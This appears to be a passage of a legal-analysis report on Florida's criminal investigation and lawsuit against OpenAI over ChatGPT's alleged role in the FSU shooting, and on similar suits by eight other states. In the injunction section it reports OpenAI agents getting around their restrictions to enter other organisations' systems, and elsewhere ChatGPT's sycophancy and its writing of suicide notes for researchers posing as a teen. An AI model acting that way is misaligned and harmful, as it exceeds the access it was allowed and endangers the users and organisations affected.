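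He was more careful on camera than in writing. In the video he said only that the gunman may have used ChatGPT for help. In the accompanying post, which Fabbro quoted, he said that OpenAI's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", which is roughly what the investigation was supposed to find out.

Uthmeier did not say what his subpoenas would ask for, according to WFSU's *Florida AG Uthmeier announces investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His office also declined to tell Caputo whether the inquiry was civil or criminal. A civil case can cost a company money or force it to change its product, while a criminal case can end in a conviction but requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. OpenAI promised to cooperate.

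Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation at a press conference in Tampa on 21 April. Prosecutors from the Office of Statewide Prosecution, the part of his office that handles criminal cases, had already done a first review of the chat logs. The civil inquiry continued alongside the criminal one. In *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*, Caputo (2026) wrote that the criminal investigation was probably the first OpenAI had faced anywhere.

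Later that month Uthmeier's office added a second case, the killing of two doctoral students from the University of South Florida. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, possessing a firearm and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, responded on the day of the press conference that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She told NPR, whose report Michigan Public republished, that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. This is also a legal argument, because it is harder to infer a criminal purpose from selling something that nearly everyone uses lawfully.

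### What the subpoenas demanded

The Florida Attorney General published a list of what prosecutors wanted from OpenAI:

- all policies and internal training materials, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves
- all policies and training materials from the same period on cooperating with the police, including when to report past, present or possible future crimes, with the dates of any changes
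- organisation charts of executives, directors and senior managers, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, for 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025
- everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting

Caputo reported that Uthmeier also described a subpoena for all of Ikner's account information. According to KOGO's *Florida's Attorney General Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had to respond by 1 May, ten days after the announcement.

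Prosecutors could use the staff lists to decide whom to question. The policies would show what OpenAI had told its employees to do about a user who seemed dangerous, and whether the rules changed after the shooting. But the published list of requested records did not include emails, safety test results or warnings from staff, which are better evidence of what particular people knew. Prosecutors may have asked for those later, since they often use a first subpoena to find out what else to request.

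OpenAI said in April that it was still cooperating with investigators. Neither side has said publicly what the company handed over, or whether it met the deadline.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, confirmed that the investigation was still open when Florida sued the company on 1 June. The office again called it ongoing on 8 September. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees. Seven months isn't long for an investigation of a large company. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a murder took place and who committed it, and Ikner's trial isn't due to start until June 2027.

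### Would a person be charged with murder?

Uthmeier told reporters that, in his prosecutors' view, if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quotes the legal reasoning he gave at the press conference. He said that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a "principal in the first degree" under Florida law, so a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be a principal in first-degree murder.

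His summary of the statute is accurate. Section 777.011, which the Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2024) reproduces, applies to anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence that someone then commits or attempts. A court can punish the helper in the same way as the person who carried out the offence, even if the helper was not present.

But Uthmeier left out that a jury must also decide what the helper intended. *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), a decision of the Florida First District Court of Appeal, sets out in full the two requirements in Florida's standard jury instruction. The defendant must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something that was meant to, and did, "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the other person to commit the crime. Hayes, who was appealing a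 robbery conviction, objected to a different part of the instruction. The court rejected his argument and found the instruction consistent with the statute.

Prosecutors would have a reasonable case that ChatGPT's answers assisted the gunman. Waters denied that ChatGPT had encouraged or promoted anything illegal, but a jury can find assistance without encouragement, and explaining how a gun works to someone who then fires it could count as assistance. An explanation of the shotgun might also count, even though the gun failed to fire, because section 777.011 covers attempts and the gunman had aimed it at a student.

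Intent is much harder to prove. The person in Uthmeier's comparison has presumably read the whole conversation, understood where it was going and kept answering. Those assumptions make a murder charge believable. Without them, the comparison shows only that the answers were useful to a killer, which is also true of many things innocent people say and sell.

He was also talking about charges, which prosecutors can bring on much less evidence than a conviction needs. In Florida, though, a grand jury must approve a first-degree murder charge.

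### The same questions in a gun shop

Suppose a man in a Tallahassee gun shop asks a clerk which ammunition fits his shotgun and how to release the safety catch. The clerk tells him, and later that day the man kills someone. The answers helped him, but the clerk has committed no crime because he had no idea what the man was going to do. The same is true if the man also asked when the student union is busiest, which is an odd question in a gun shop but has plenty of harmless explanations.

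Now suppose the customer also asks how many victims it would take for a shooting at the university to make the national news. Most assistants would stop serving him, and some would call the police. One who didn't care and went on to explain the safety catch would have behaved terribly. But he still wouldn't be guilty of murder, because he would have to want the shooting to happen, not just be indifferent to it.

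He might be guilty of manslaughter, a less serious crime. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", roughly a reckless disregard for other people's lives. Prosecutors would also have to show that his answer was a cause of the deaths, and his lawyer would argue that the customer made his own decision and could have read the manual.

Finally, suppose the customer says he is going to shoot students at noon and asks how the safety catch works, and the assistant shows him. The assistant may say he only wanted to help or thought it was a joke, but the jurors can convict him if they think he believed the customer. People seldom state their intentions, so juries infer them from what someone knew and did, and there is no innocent reason to give that help at that moment.

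Courts have long disagreed about how far knowledge alone can prove intent. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, discusses *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. He gave them no special treatment and charged them no more than anyone else. The court decided he had committed no crime, because he did not mean to further their business and had no stake in it. Sheppard, who teaches criminal law and has defended a mass shooter, expects OpenAI's developers to make the same defence.

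*Lauria* helps OpenAI less than she suggests. The judges were dealing with a minor offence, and they said that someone who knowingly provided a service for a serious crime, such as collecting a ransom, might be guilty on that knowledge alone. Florida courts don't have to follow a California decision, and Florida doesn't require a helper to have any stake in the crime. If an OpenAI employee had known that a user was about to commit murder and let ChatGPT go on helping him, *Lauria* would offer little protection.

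The published messages are closest to the example of the customer who asks about news coverage. Sheppard writes that the young man "had made his intentions clear", but he doesn't state a plan to attack anyone in any of those messages. His questions about victims and publicity should have alarmed any human reader, and a jury might well decide that a person who read them all and kept answering must have known what he intended. But the jury would have to infer that knowledge, and then infer the person's own intent from it.

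### How a company can have a guilty mind

Uthmeier is right that companies can commit crimes. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gives examples including Volkswagen, for cheating on emissions tests, and Exxon, for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In April 2026 a court imposed more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties on Purdue Pharma for its part in the opioid crisis.

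A company has no mind, so courts judge its intent by the intent of the people who work for it. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, federal courts have held a company guilty when an employee commits a crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code, a set of draft laws that many states have borrowed from, makes it harder to convict a company of a serious crime. It generally requires that the board or a senior manager took part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it.

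In some federal cases prosecutors have also added together what different employees knew. If one bank clerk knows that a customer withdrew a large sum and another knows that withdrawals of that size must be reported, a court can treat the bank as knowing both. Courts have been much less willing to use this method to find that a company intended harm when no individual employee did.

If a human employee had knowingly helped the gunman, prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was guilty through that employee. But a program wrote the answers, and as Uthmeier himself said, "ChatGPT is not a person". To convict OpenAI of aiding a murder, even under the broad federal rule, prosecutors would need to find someone at the company who wanted the shooting to happen, and nobody has suggested that such a person exists.

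Uthmeier's description of the inquiry points to a different kind of charge, based on recklessness or negligence rather than a conscious intent that somebody be killed. He told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people must answer for it if they knew such tragedies might happen and "still turned to profit". Selling a product despite knowing that a tragedy might happen is recklessness, and failing to do what one should have done is negligence.

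The lawyers whom AFP consulted also thought recklessness and negligence were the most plausible charges. They added that such offences are often misdemeanours, with light sentences, but manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony in Florida. For that charge, prosecutors would probably have to show three things about OpenAI's staff:

1. Before 17 April 2025, someone with real authority over ChatGPT knew that it might help people who were planning violence.
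2. That person could have reduced the danger and consciously chose not to, in a way that went far beyond an ordinary mistake.
3. A safer design would have stopped ChatGPT from giving the answers, and without those answers the two men would probably not have died.

The third point may be the hardest to prove, because the accused man had access to guns and knew the campus. Evidence from after the shooting would be of limited use on the first point. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in the British Columbia school shooting, and Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that alarmed employees had considered calling the police. That shows employees could recognise a dangerous user, but it happened two months after the Florida State attack, so it can't prove what anyone at the company knew before that attack.

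OpenAI might also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. The law's exception for criminal cases covers only federal crimes, so it could still bar a state prosecution. Courts have not yet settled whether it protects a chatbot's own answers.

### What criminal lawyers make of it

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks OpenAI could be convicted, at least in theory. He told AFP that a more compelling case would involve "internal documents recognising these risks and maybe not taking them seriously enough". He said prosecutors could win without such documents, but that it would be difficult in practice. He also said the product "encouraged this crime", but none of the published messages shows it doing so.

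Brandon Garrett of Duke University said a criminal case is much harder to prove than a civil one. He would prefer rules from Congress and the federal government, which he called "a much more sensible system".

Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free speech law at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said Uthmeier would have a difficult case. In WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), he also asked how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. This is a serious objection, because a company that could be criminally punished for missing one murderer would have a strong incentive to watch all its users closely and report many innocent ones.

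Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, was more sympathetic to the investigation. She called it "an incredibly important case" because it draws attention to the dangers of these systems, whatever the outcome. That is a reason to welcome the inquiry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is guilty, and a prosecutor shouldn't charge anyone merely to start a debate.

Sheppard goes further than any of them in saying what the law should be. She accepts that it can't treat a chatbot as an accomplice today, because software has no wish for a crime to succeed, but she doesn't think regulation alone is enough. She suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, where a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and produces answers that plainly aid it. She admits that this leaves open whom to punish and how. A court applying her rule would have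 to decide what it means for a language model to have "full knowledge", and Ikner's would be a difficult first case.

Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody blames when a driver uses its car to commit manslaughter. The comparison works for the questions about how a gun operates, but it is less convincing for the exchange about victims and news coverage because a car, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't receive a written question about killing people before someone uses it.

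None of these lawyers expects a conviction to be easy under current law. They disagree mostly about whether the law should cover OpenAI and whether a prosecution is worth attempting.

### Uthmeier's proposal for a new crime

On 8 September Uthmeier asked for a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including businesses with practical control over its training or safety settings. He conceded that "You can't lock up a company behind bars" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The penalties would be heavy fines, payments to victims, court monitoring and possibly a suspension of business in Florida.

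His office had not drafted the bill or said what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. The law's effect would depend largely on that requirement. If prosecutors had to prove that managers intended to help a criminal, the law would add little to section 777.011. If they didn't have to prove anyone's state of mind, a company could be guilty because of one bad answer among billions, however careful it had been. A recklessness standard would fall between these extremes and would fit Uthmeier's questions about how much executives knew.

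The proposal suggests he has doubts about the existing law, though he has not said so. He can't use it in the Florida State case, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people under criminal laws passed after they acted. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also reported that legislators were unlikely to consider it before their regular session in March 2027.

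### The politics of the investigation

Uthmeier and Governor Ron DeSantis, who appointed him, belong to a small group of Republicans who want states to regulate AI. According to Caputo, the governor's "AI Bill of Rights" stalled because the House, on orders from the White House, never scheduled a committee hearing for it. H 659, a House bill on people's interactions with AI, also died in a subcommittee on 13 March (Florida Senate, 2026).

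DeSantis then called a special session for the week after the criminal investigation began, partly to revive his proposal. Senator Brodeur introduced the new version, SB 2-D, which the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) describes as giving Floridians certain rights over the use of AI. The House speaker, Danny Perez, a Republican who had long feuded with the governor, remained sceptical. In September Uthmeier was still asking legislators for new powers over AI companies.

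President Trump has resisted this kind of state law. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Byron Donalds, the congressman then favoured to succeed DeSantis as governor, sided with Trump. WFSU reported that Jimmy Patronis, another Florida Republican in Congress, used the shooting to argue for his SHIELD Act, which would repeal Section 230.

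All of this makes an investigation more attractive to Uthmeier. He can use the state's ordinary criminal and consumer laws without a vote in the House, and the White House can't easily call a murder statute an AI regulation. That may help explain his timing, but it doesn't make the investigation improper. An attorney general's job is to enforce existing law, and his prosecutors had chat logs that any prosecutor would have wanted to read.

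He was also campaigning. Payne (2026), in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, describes him as an aggressive culture warrior who has used the office for attention-grabbing moves and has clashed with organisations from the NFL to Planned Parenthood. His confident statements about murder charges fit that style. But by attacking a leading AI company, he was disagreeing with a president who is popular among the Republican voters he needed in November.

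The main controversy in Uthmeier's race was the Hope Florida scandal, not OpenAI. The scandal concerned a charity linked to the governor's wife, and a grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the centre of it. His Democratic opponent, the former state senator Jose Javier Rodriguez, promised to investigate Uthmeier's role. Uthmeier won on 3 November, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the OpenAI investigation. He will still be attorney general when legislators meet in March 2027 and when Ikner's trial is due to begin three months later.

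## What is Florida asking the civil courts to do?

Florida wants a court to fine OpenAI, make it pay damages and order changes to ChatGPT. It also wants the court to bar the company, until the trial, from developing new models without independent safeguards. For most of their claims, the state's civil lawyers have to convince a jury that OpenAI more likely than not misled its customers, treated them unfairly or sold them something dangerous. Unlike the prosecutors in the criminal investigation, they don't have to show that anyone at the company wanted a crime to happen.

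James Uthmeier filed the lawsuit on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, in central Florida. The Florida Attorney General's Office's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against five OpenAI entities, nine of them also against Sam Altman. OpenAI was then preparing to file for a share listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

### The consumer-protection claims

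Four of the claims rest on FDUTPA, Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It forbids deceptive, unfair or unconscionable business practices, and each of these categories has its own legal test.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page, which describes the product as "Built with safety in mind", followed by the state's reply, "Not so" (Waagmeester, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*). Florida also cites a post telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and advertisements that showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's health but didn't mention that its answers can be wrong.

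The claim about reliability looks weaker than the one about safety. Florida cites a study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news. It also cites cases of lawyers fined by courts for relying on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. But ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and a jury may think that reasonable adults know this by now. Parents have less reason to doubt a statement that a product keeps teenagers safe by default.

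To prove unfairness, Florida must show that a practice offends public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. The harm must also outweigh the benefits, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The state objects to ChatGPT's weak age checks, features that encourage compulsive use, and tendency to agree with users. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites researchers who posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes for an imaginary 13-year-old girl. These findings are serious, but a jury would also have to weigh what Florida's millions of ChatGPT users gain from the product, and the state says almost nothing about that.

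The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", which OpenAI disputes. Waagmeester reported that OpenAI told NPR it uses a tool to predict users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it is unsure of. The state may be right about verification, since the tool only predicts ages. But if the tool works reasonably well, "no gatekeeping" is an exaggeration.

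The other unfairness claim relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. For a service that isn't aimed at children, this duty applies when the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. Florida infers this knowledge from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT. That may not be enough, because knowing that some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. Records from OpenAI's age-prediction tool could be better evidence for the state.

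The unconscionability claim looks the weakest of the four. Under the test Florida quotes, a consumer must have had no meaningful choice, and the contract must contain terms that unreasonably favour the company. On choice, the state points out that users must accept OpenAI's terms or go without the service, which is true of most websites. To show that the terms are one-sided, it alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safeguards, which may be real wrongs but aren't contract terms.

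### Negligence, defects and public nuisance

To prove negligence, Florida must show that OpenAI owed the public a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm as a result. Gross negligence also requires conscious disregard for people's safety. The state's best evidence here concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a rival Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. An employee said that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

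When it announced the lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of "concealing serious risks". But the complaint quotes a technical report that OpenAI published in 2023, which warned that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes". The report helps Florida prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. It also makes concealment harder to prove, although few ChatGPT customers are likely to have read it.

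Two claims come from product-liability law, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect and because its dangers outweigh its benefits. The state also says safer designs were available, but it describes them vaguely. One is ChatGPT without "the harm-causing features". Another would have OpenAI listen to its scientists and keep its safety teams, which concerns how to run a company rather than how to design a chatbot. A jury could evaluate a more specific proposal, such as ending a conversation when a user combines questions about guns with suicidal messages.

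In its second product claim, failure to warn, Florida alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that teenagers might become addicted to it. A warning might have helped parents, but it would have done little for the victims at Florida State University, who weren't the ones using ChatGPT.

Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove than deception under FDUTPA. The state must show that OpenAI made a false statement about something important, knew it was false and meant people to rely on it, and that people did rely on it and were harmed as a result. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes carelessness, so the state will need evidence of actual knowledge.

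The last claim is public nuisance, which originally covered things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. The state must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, such as public health. States have used this theory against tobacco and opioid companies, with mixed results. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, calling it an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI may be easier to sue than a gun maker, because it runs ChatGPT continuously and can change it after customers start using it.

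All ten claims also face disputes about causation, Section 230 and free speech.

### What Florida could win

Florida wants a permanent order requiring OpenAI to stop the practices the state considers illegal, warn users of the risks and get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. It also seeks damages, including punitive damages, and legal costs. Uthmeier said at a press conference that OpenAI must pay "by opening up their checkbook and changing the program", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

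The complaint doesn't estimate the state's losses. The fines are easier to estimate because a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. If a judge counted every conversation as a violation, it would be far higher. OpenAI was taking in $200 million every three days in the spring of 2026, so the required changes to ChatGPT could matter more to it than a fine of that size.

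### Why Florida sued Altman himself

Florida's lawyers have to show that Altman himself took part in the company's alleged wrongdoing, because a chief executive isn't liable for everything his company does wrong. They allege that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The second allegation is much more specific, and witnesses could confirm or deny it.

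The allegation about Altman's decision is less useful for the Florida State case. The state lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and Phoenix Ikner isn't among them, although he probably used it too. Florida would need to show which model he used before it could connect Altman's alleged decision to the shooting.

The state also uses Altman's warnings about AI against him. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Florida argues that he knew ChatGPT could cause harm, up to human extinction, and released it anyway. But the state needs to prove he knew that the current chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, which is different from believing that some future AI could kill everyone.

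Altman may ask to be dismissed from the case before trial. He lives in California, and Florida courts generally can't hear claims against an out-of-state executive over what he did elsewhere for his company, unless he is accused of fraud or another intentional wrong. Florida left him out of its fraud claim but does accuse him of deception under FDUTPA, and its lawyers will probably rely on that accusation to keep him in the case.

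### How much came from the profile?

Florida's complaint draws heavily on the New Yorker profile, which is the source for 23 of its 128 footnotes. The state quotes the board member's full remark about "almost a sociopathic lack of concern". One part of the complaint, headed "Sam Altman's Dangerous and Deceptive Management of OpenAI", recounts his career from his first start-up onwards, mostly from the profile. The state cites the public transcript of Sutskever's deposition for the Sutskever memos, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Florida had the memos themselves.

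The complaint therefore doesn't corroborate the profile, and it gets some details wrong. It alleges that Altman told OpenAI's president that lawyers had excused a new model from safety review, but in Mira Murati's sworn account, he told her. The complaint also misstates the dispute over Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to Dario Amodei's notes, Altman denied that a new clause gave Microsoft a veto, but Florida alleges he denied that Amodei's own safety clause had ever existed.

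At a trial, the state couldn't read the profile to the jury as proof, because OpenAI's lawyers can't cross-examine an anonymous source. It would have to call people with firsthand knowledge, such as Murati or the former directors. Courts also restrict the use of evidence that someone is generally dishonest to suggest that he was dishonest on a particular occasion, so the jury may never hear what happened at Y Combinator. Florida has a better chance with an episode from December 2022, because it concerns the safety of the product the state is suing over. Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and directors who asked for proof found that the panel hadn't approved some of them.

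### A summer in federal court

OpenAI moved the lawsuit to the federal court in Fort Pierce. A defendant can do this if the plaintiff's claims arise under federal law, and OpenAI argued that Florida's did because they cited COPPA. Judge Aileen Cannon took over the case. She is best known for dismissing the classified-documents case against Donald Trump, who had appointed her.

On 10 July the state asked Cannon to remand the case, which would send it back to Highlands County. Its lawyers pointed out that the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. They described the alleged COPPA violations as one of several ways to prove that OpenAI had broken Florida's consumer law. This helped the state because a jury could find OpenAI's practices unfair without considering COPPA.

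Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. She found that relying on a breach of federal law does not by itself give a federal court jurisdiction over state consumer claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). FDUTPA treats a breach of certain other laws as a breach of FDUTPA itself. Florida had used COPPA in that way, as a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct, but was still suing under state law.

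She also rejected a complete preemption argument. Congress occasionally takes over a subject so thoroughly that courts treat any state claim about it as a federal one, but she found that it hadn't done so here. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that it complied with COPPA, or that COPPA bars Florida's claim.

### The request to stop new models

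On 28 September, less than three weeks after news of the remand, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the lawsuit continued. The requests, as Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, described them, go well beyond fixing ChatGPT's advertising. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new AI models that lack independent safety guardrails
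- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- make ChatGPT less human-like, including in its use of the first person, and stop it prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

The restrictions on new models and on minors would apply to Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

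Much of the new evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Uthmeier cited several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and entered, or tried to enter, other organisations' systems. He also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents examined so far weren't known to have caused real-world harm.

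To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a party must usually show that it is likely to win the case, that it faces harm a later judgment couldn't repair, that it has no adequate alternative such as damages, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts often presume irreparable harm when a state agency is enforcing a law, and money can't repair a death. OpenAI can point out that Uthmeier waited almost four months after suing before he asked for the order, but OpenAI caused much of that delay by taking the case to federal court.

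The requests about advertising and young children's data have the best chance, because they match claims in the complaint and judges often order businesses to stop making misleading statements. But the order would have to specify which statements. Uthmeier said in a video, "Stop calling it safe", which is too vague for an order because it leaves unclear whether OpenAI could still write that one model is safer than another.

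Keeping every minor off ChatGPT is a much larger step. The complaint asked for parental consent for children under 13, not a ban on 17-year-olds. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with more safeguards and parental controls. Florida would need to explain why these measures aren't enough and why teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork should lose it before a trial. The request about human-like language is narrower, but it would require a judge to decide in advance how a chatbot may talk, which invites a free-speech objection.

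The request about new models is the hardest to justify. FDUTPA protects consumers from bad business practices, and a model that OpenAI is still developing hasn't reached any consumer. Florida objects to inadequate safety testing in its complaint, but doesn't list stopping model development among the remedies. The agent incidents have little to do with what ChatGPT tells children or gunmen. Florida could amend its complaint to cover them, but it would have to show how they harmed people in Florida.

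An injunction must also describe clearly what it forbids. A court would have to decide who counts as independent, which guardrails are good enough and how large a change makes a model "new". Judges don't usually have the staff or expertise to supervise this. A regulator might, but Florida had no AI regulator.

News outlets don't appear to have reported any hearing or ruling on the request by early December 2026, almost ten weeks after Uthmeier made it.

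### Did Altman ask for this?

Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that OpenAI and Altman had "publicly endorsed" what Florida was asking for, and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". In Greek legend, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. In the video, Uthmeier said Altman could join the state's request if he had "meant what he said about slowing down", Stan reported. Perry (2026) reported in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Uthmeier also argued OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology.

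Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman had backed a call for a slowdown that Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, made that September. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had also just announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards and "alignment improvements".

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The distinction is reasonable. Even if every leading company would accept a six-month delay provided its rivals did too, an order against OpenAI alone would delay only OpenAI. Google and Anthropic would gain a lead, and people would be using other powerful models in the meantime. Altman can therefore want the general rule and oppose the single order without contradicting himself. Florida's own evidence supports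 treating the companies alike, since the incidents in the Axios report also involved Anthropic's models.

The reply is less convincing as a promise to cooperate with states, because in June OpenAI had asked Congress for a law that would override state rules on the most severe AI risks. Such a law would leave Florida little to work on with OpenAI in this area.

A judge is unlikely to treat Altman's support for a slowdown as consent to an injunction. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke Florida law, and he hadn't called for a ban on teenage users or on a chatbot calling itself "I". But his statements and the pause could help Uthmeier, because it is hard for OpenAI to claim that stopping for better safeguards would ruin it when it has just stopped voluntarily. OpenAI can answer that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida's best response is that OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes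 and would alone decide whether the new safeguards were good enough.

### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the suits a coordinated bipartisan effort. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same article noted that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

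The eight states' claims are much like Florida's. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the company was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans".

But the eight states' legal claims are narrower than Florida's. They rely on state consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026), while Florida added negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. The eight states therefore don't have to prove some of the hardest points in Florida's case, such as that ChatGPT is legally a defective product. Xinhua describes the suits as against OpenAI alone and doesn't mention Altman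 as a defendant. If he isn't one, the states won't have to prove what he personally decided.

They want changes to ChatGPT, fines and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI (models that help make themselves or their successors more capable) unless OpenAI can show that these models are aligned with human values. That restriction would cover fewer models than Florida's request, but its condition may be harder to meet because researchers have no agreed way to prove that a model is aligned, whereas a company can hire an outside auditor.

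The states have reason to think consumer law can work against a technology company. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. OpenAI responded to the eight states much as it had to Florida, by listing its protections for young people and calling for industry-wide rules. Courts in nine states could now issue conflicting orders to OpenAI, which strengthens its case for a single national rule. Congress has not passed one, so the states can use only existing laws.

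## Should OpenAI have noticed the danger and warned someone?

Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI saw Phoenix Ikner's messages before the shooting at Florida State University. The victims suing the company say that somebody should have, and that a well-designed ChatGPT would have recognised where his questions were leading, stopped answering and alerted a person who could call the police. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no legal duty to warn anyone.

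### Four lawsuits in Tallahassee

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued first. She filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* against eleven OpenAI companies and Ikner in the federal court for the Northern District of Florida on Sunday 10 May 2026. Her lawyers announced the suit outside the Tallahassee courthouse the next day, according to Waagmeester's *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (2026).

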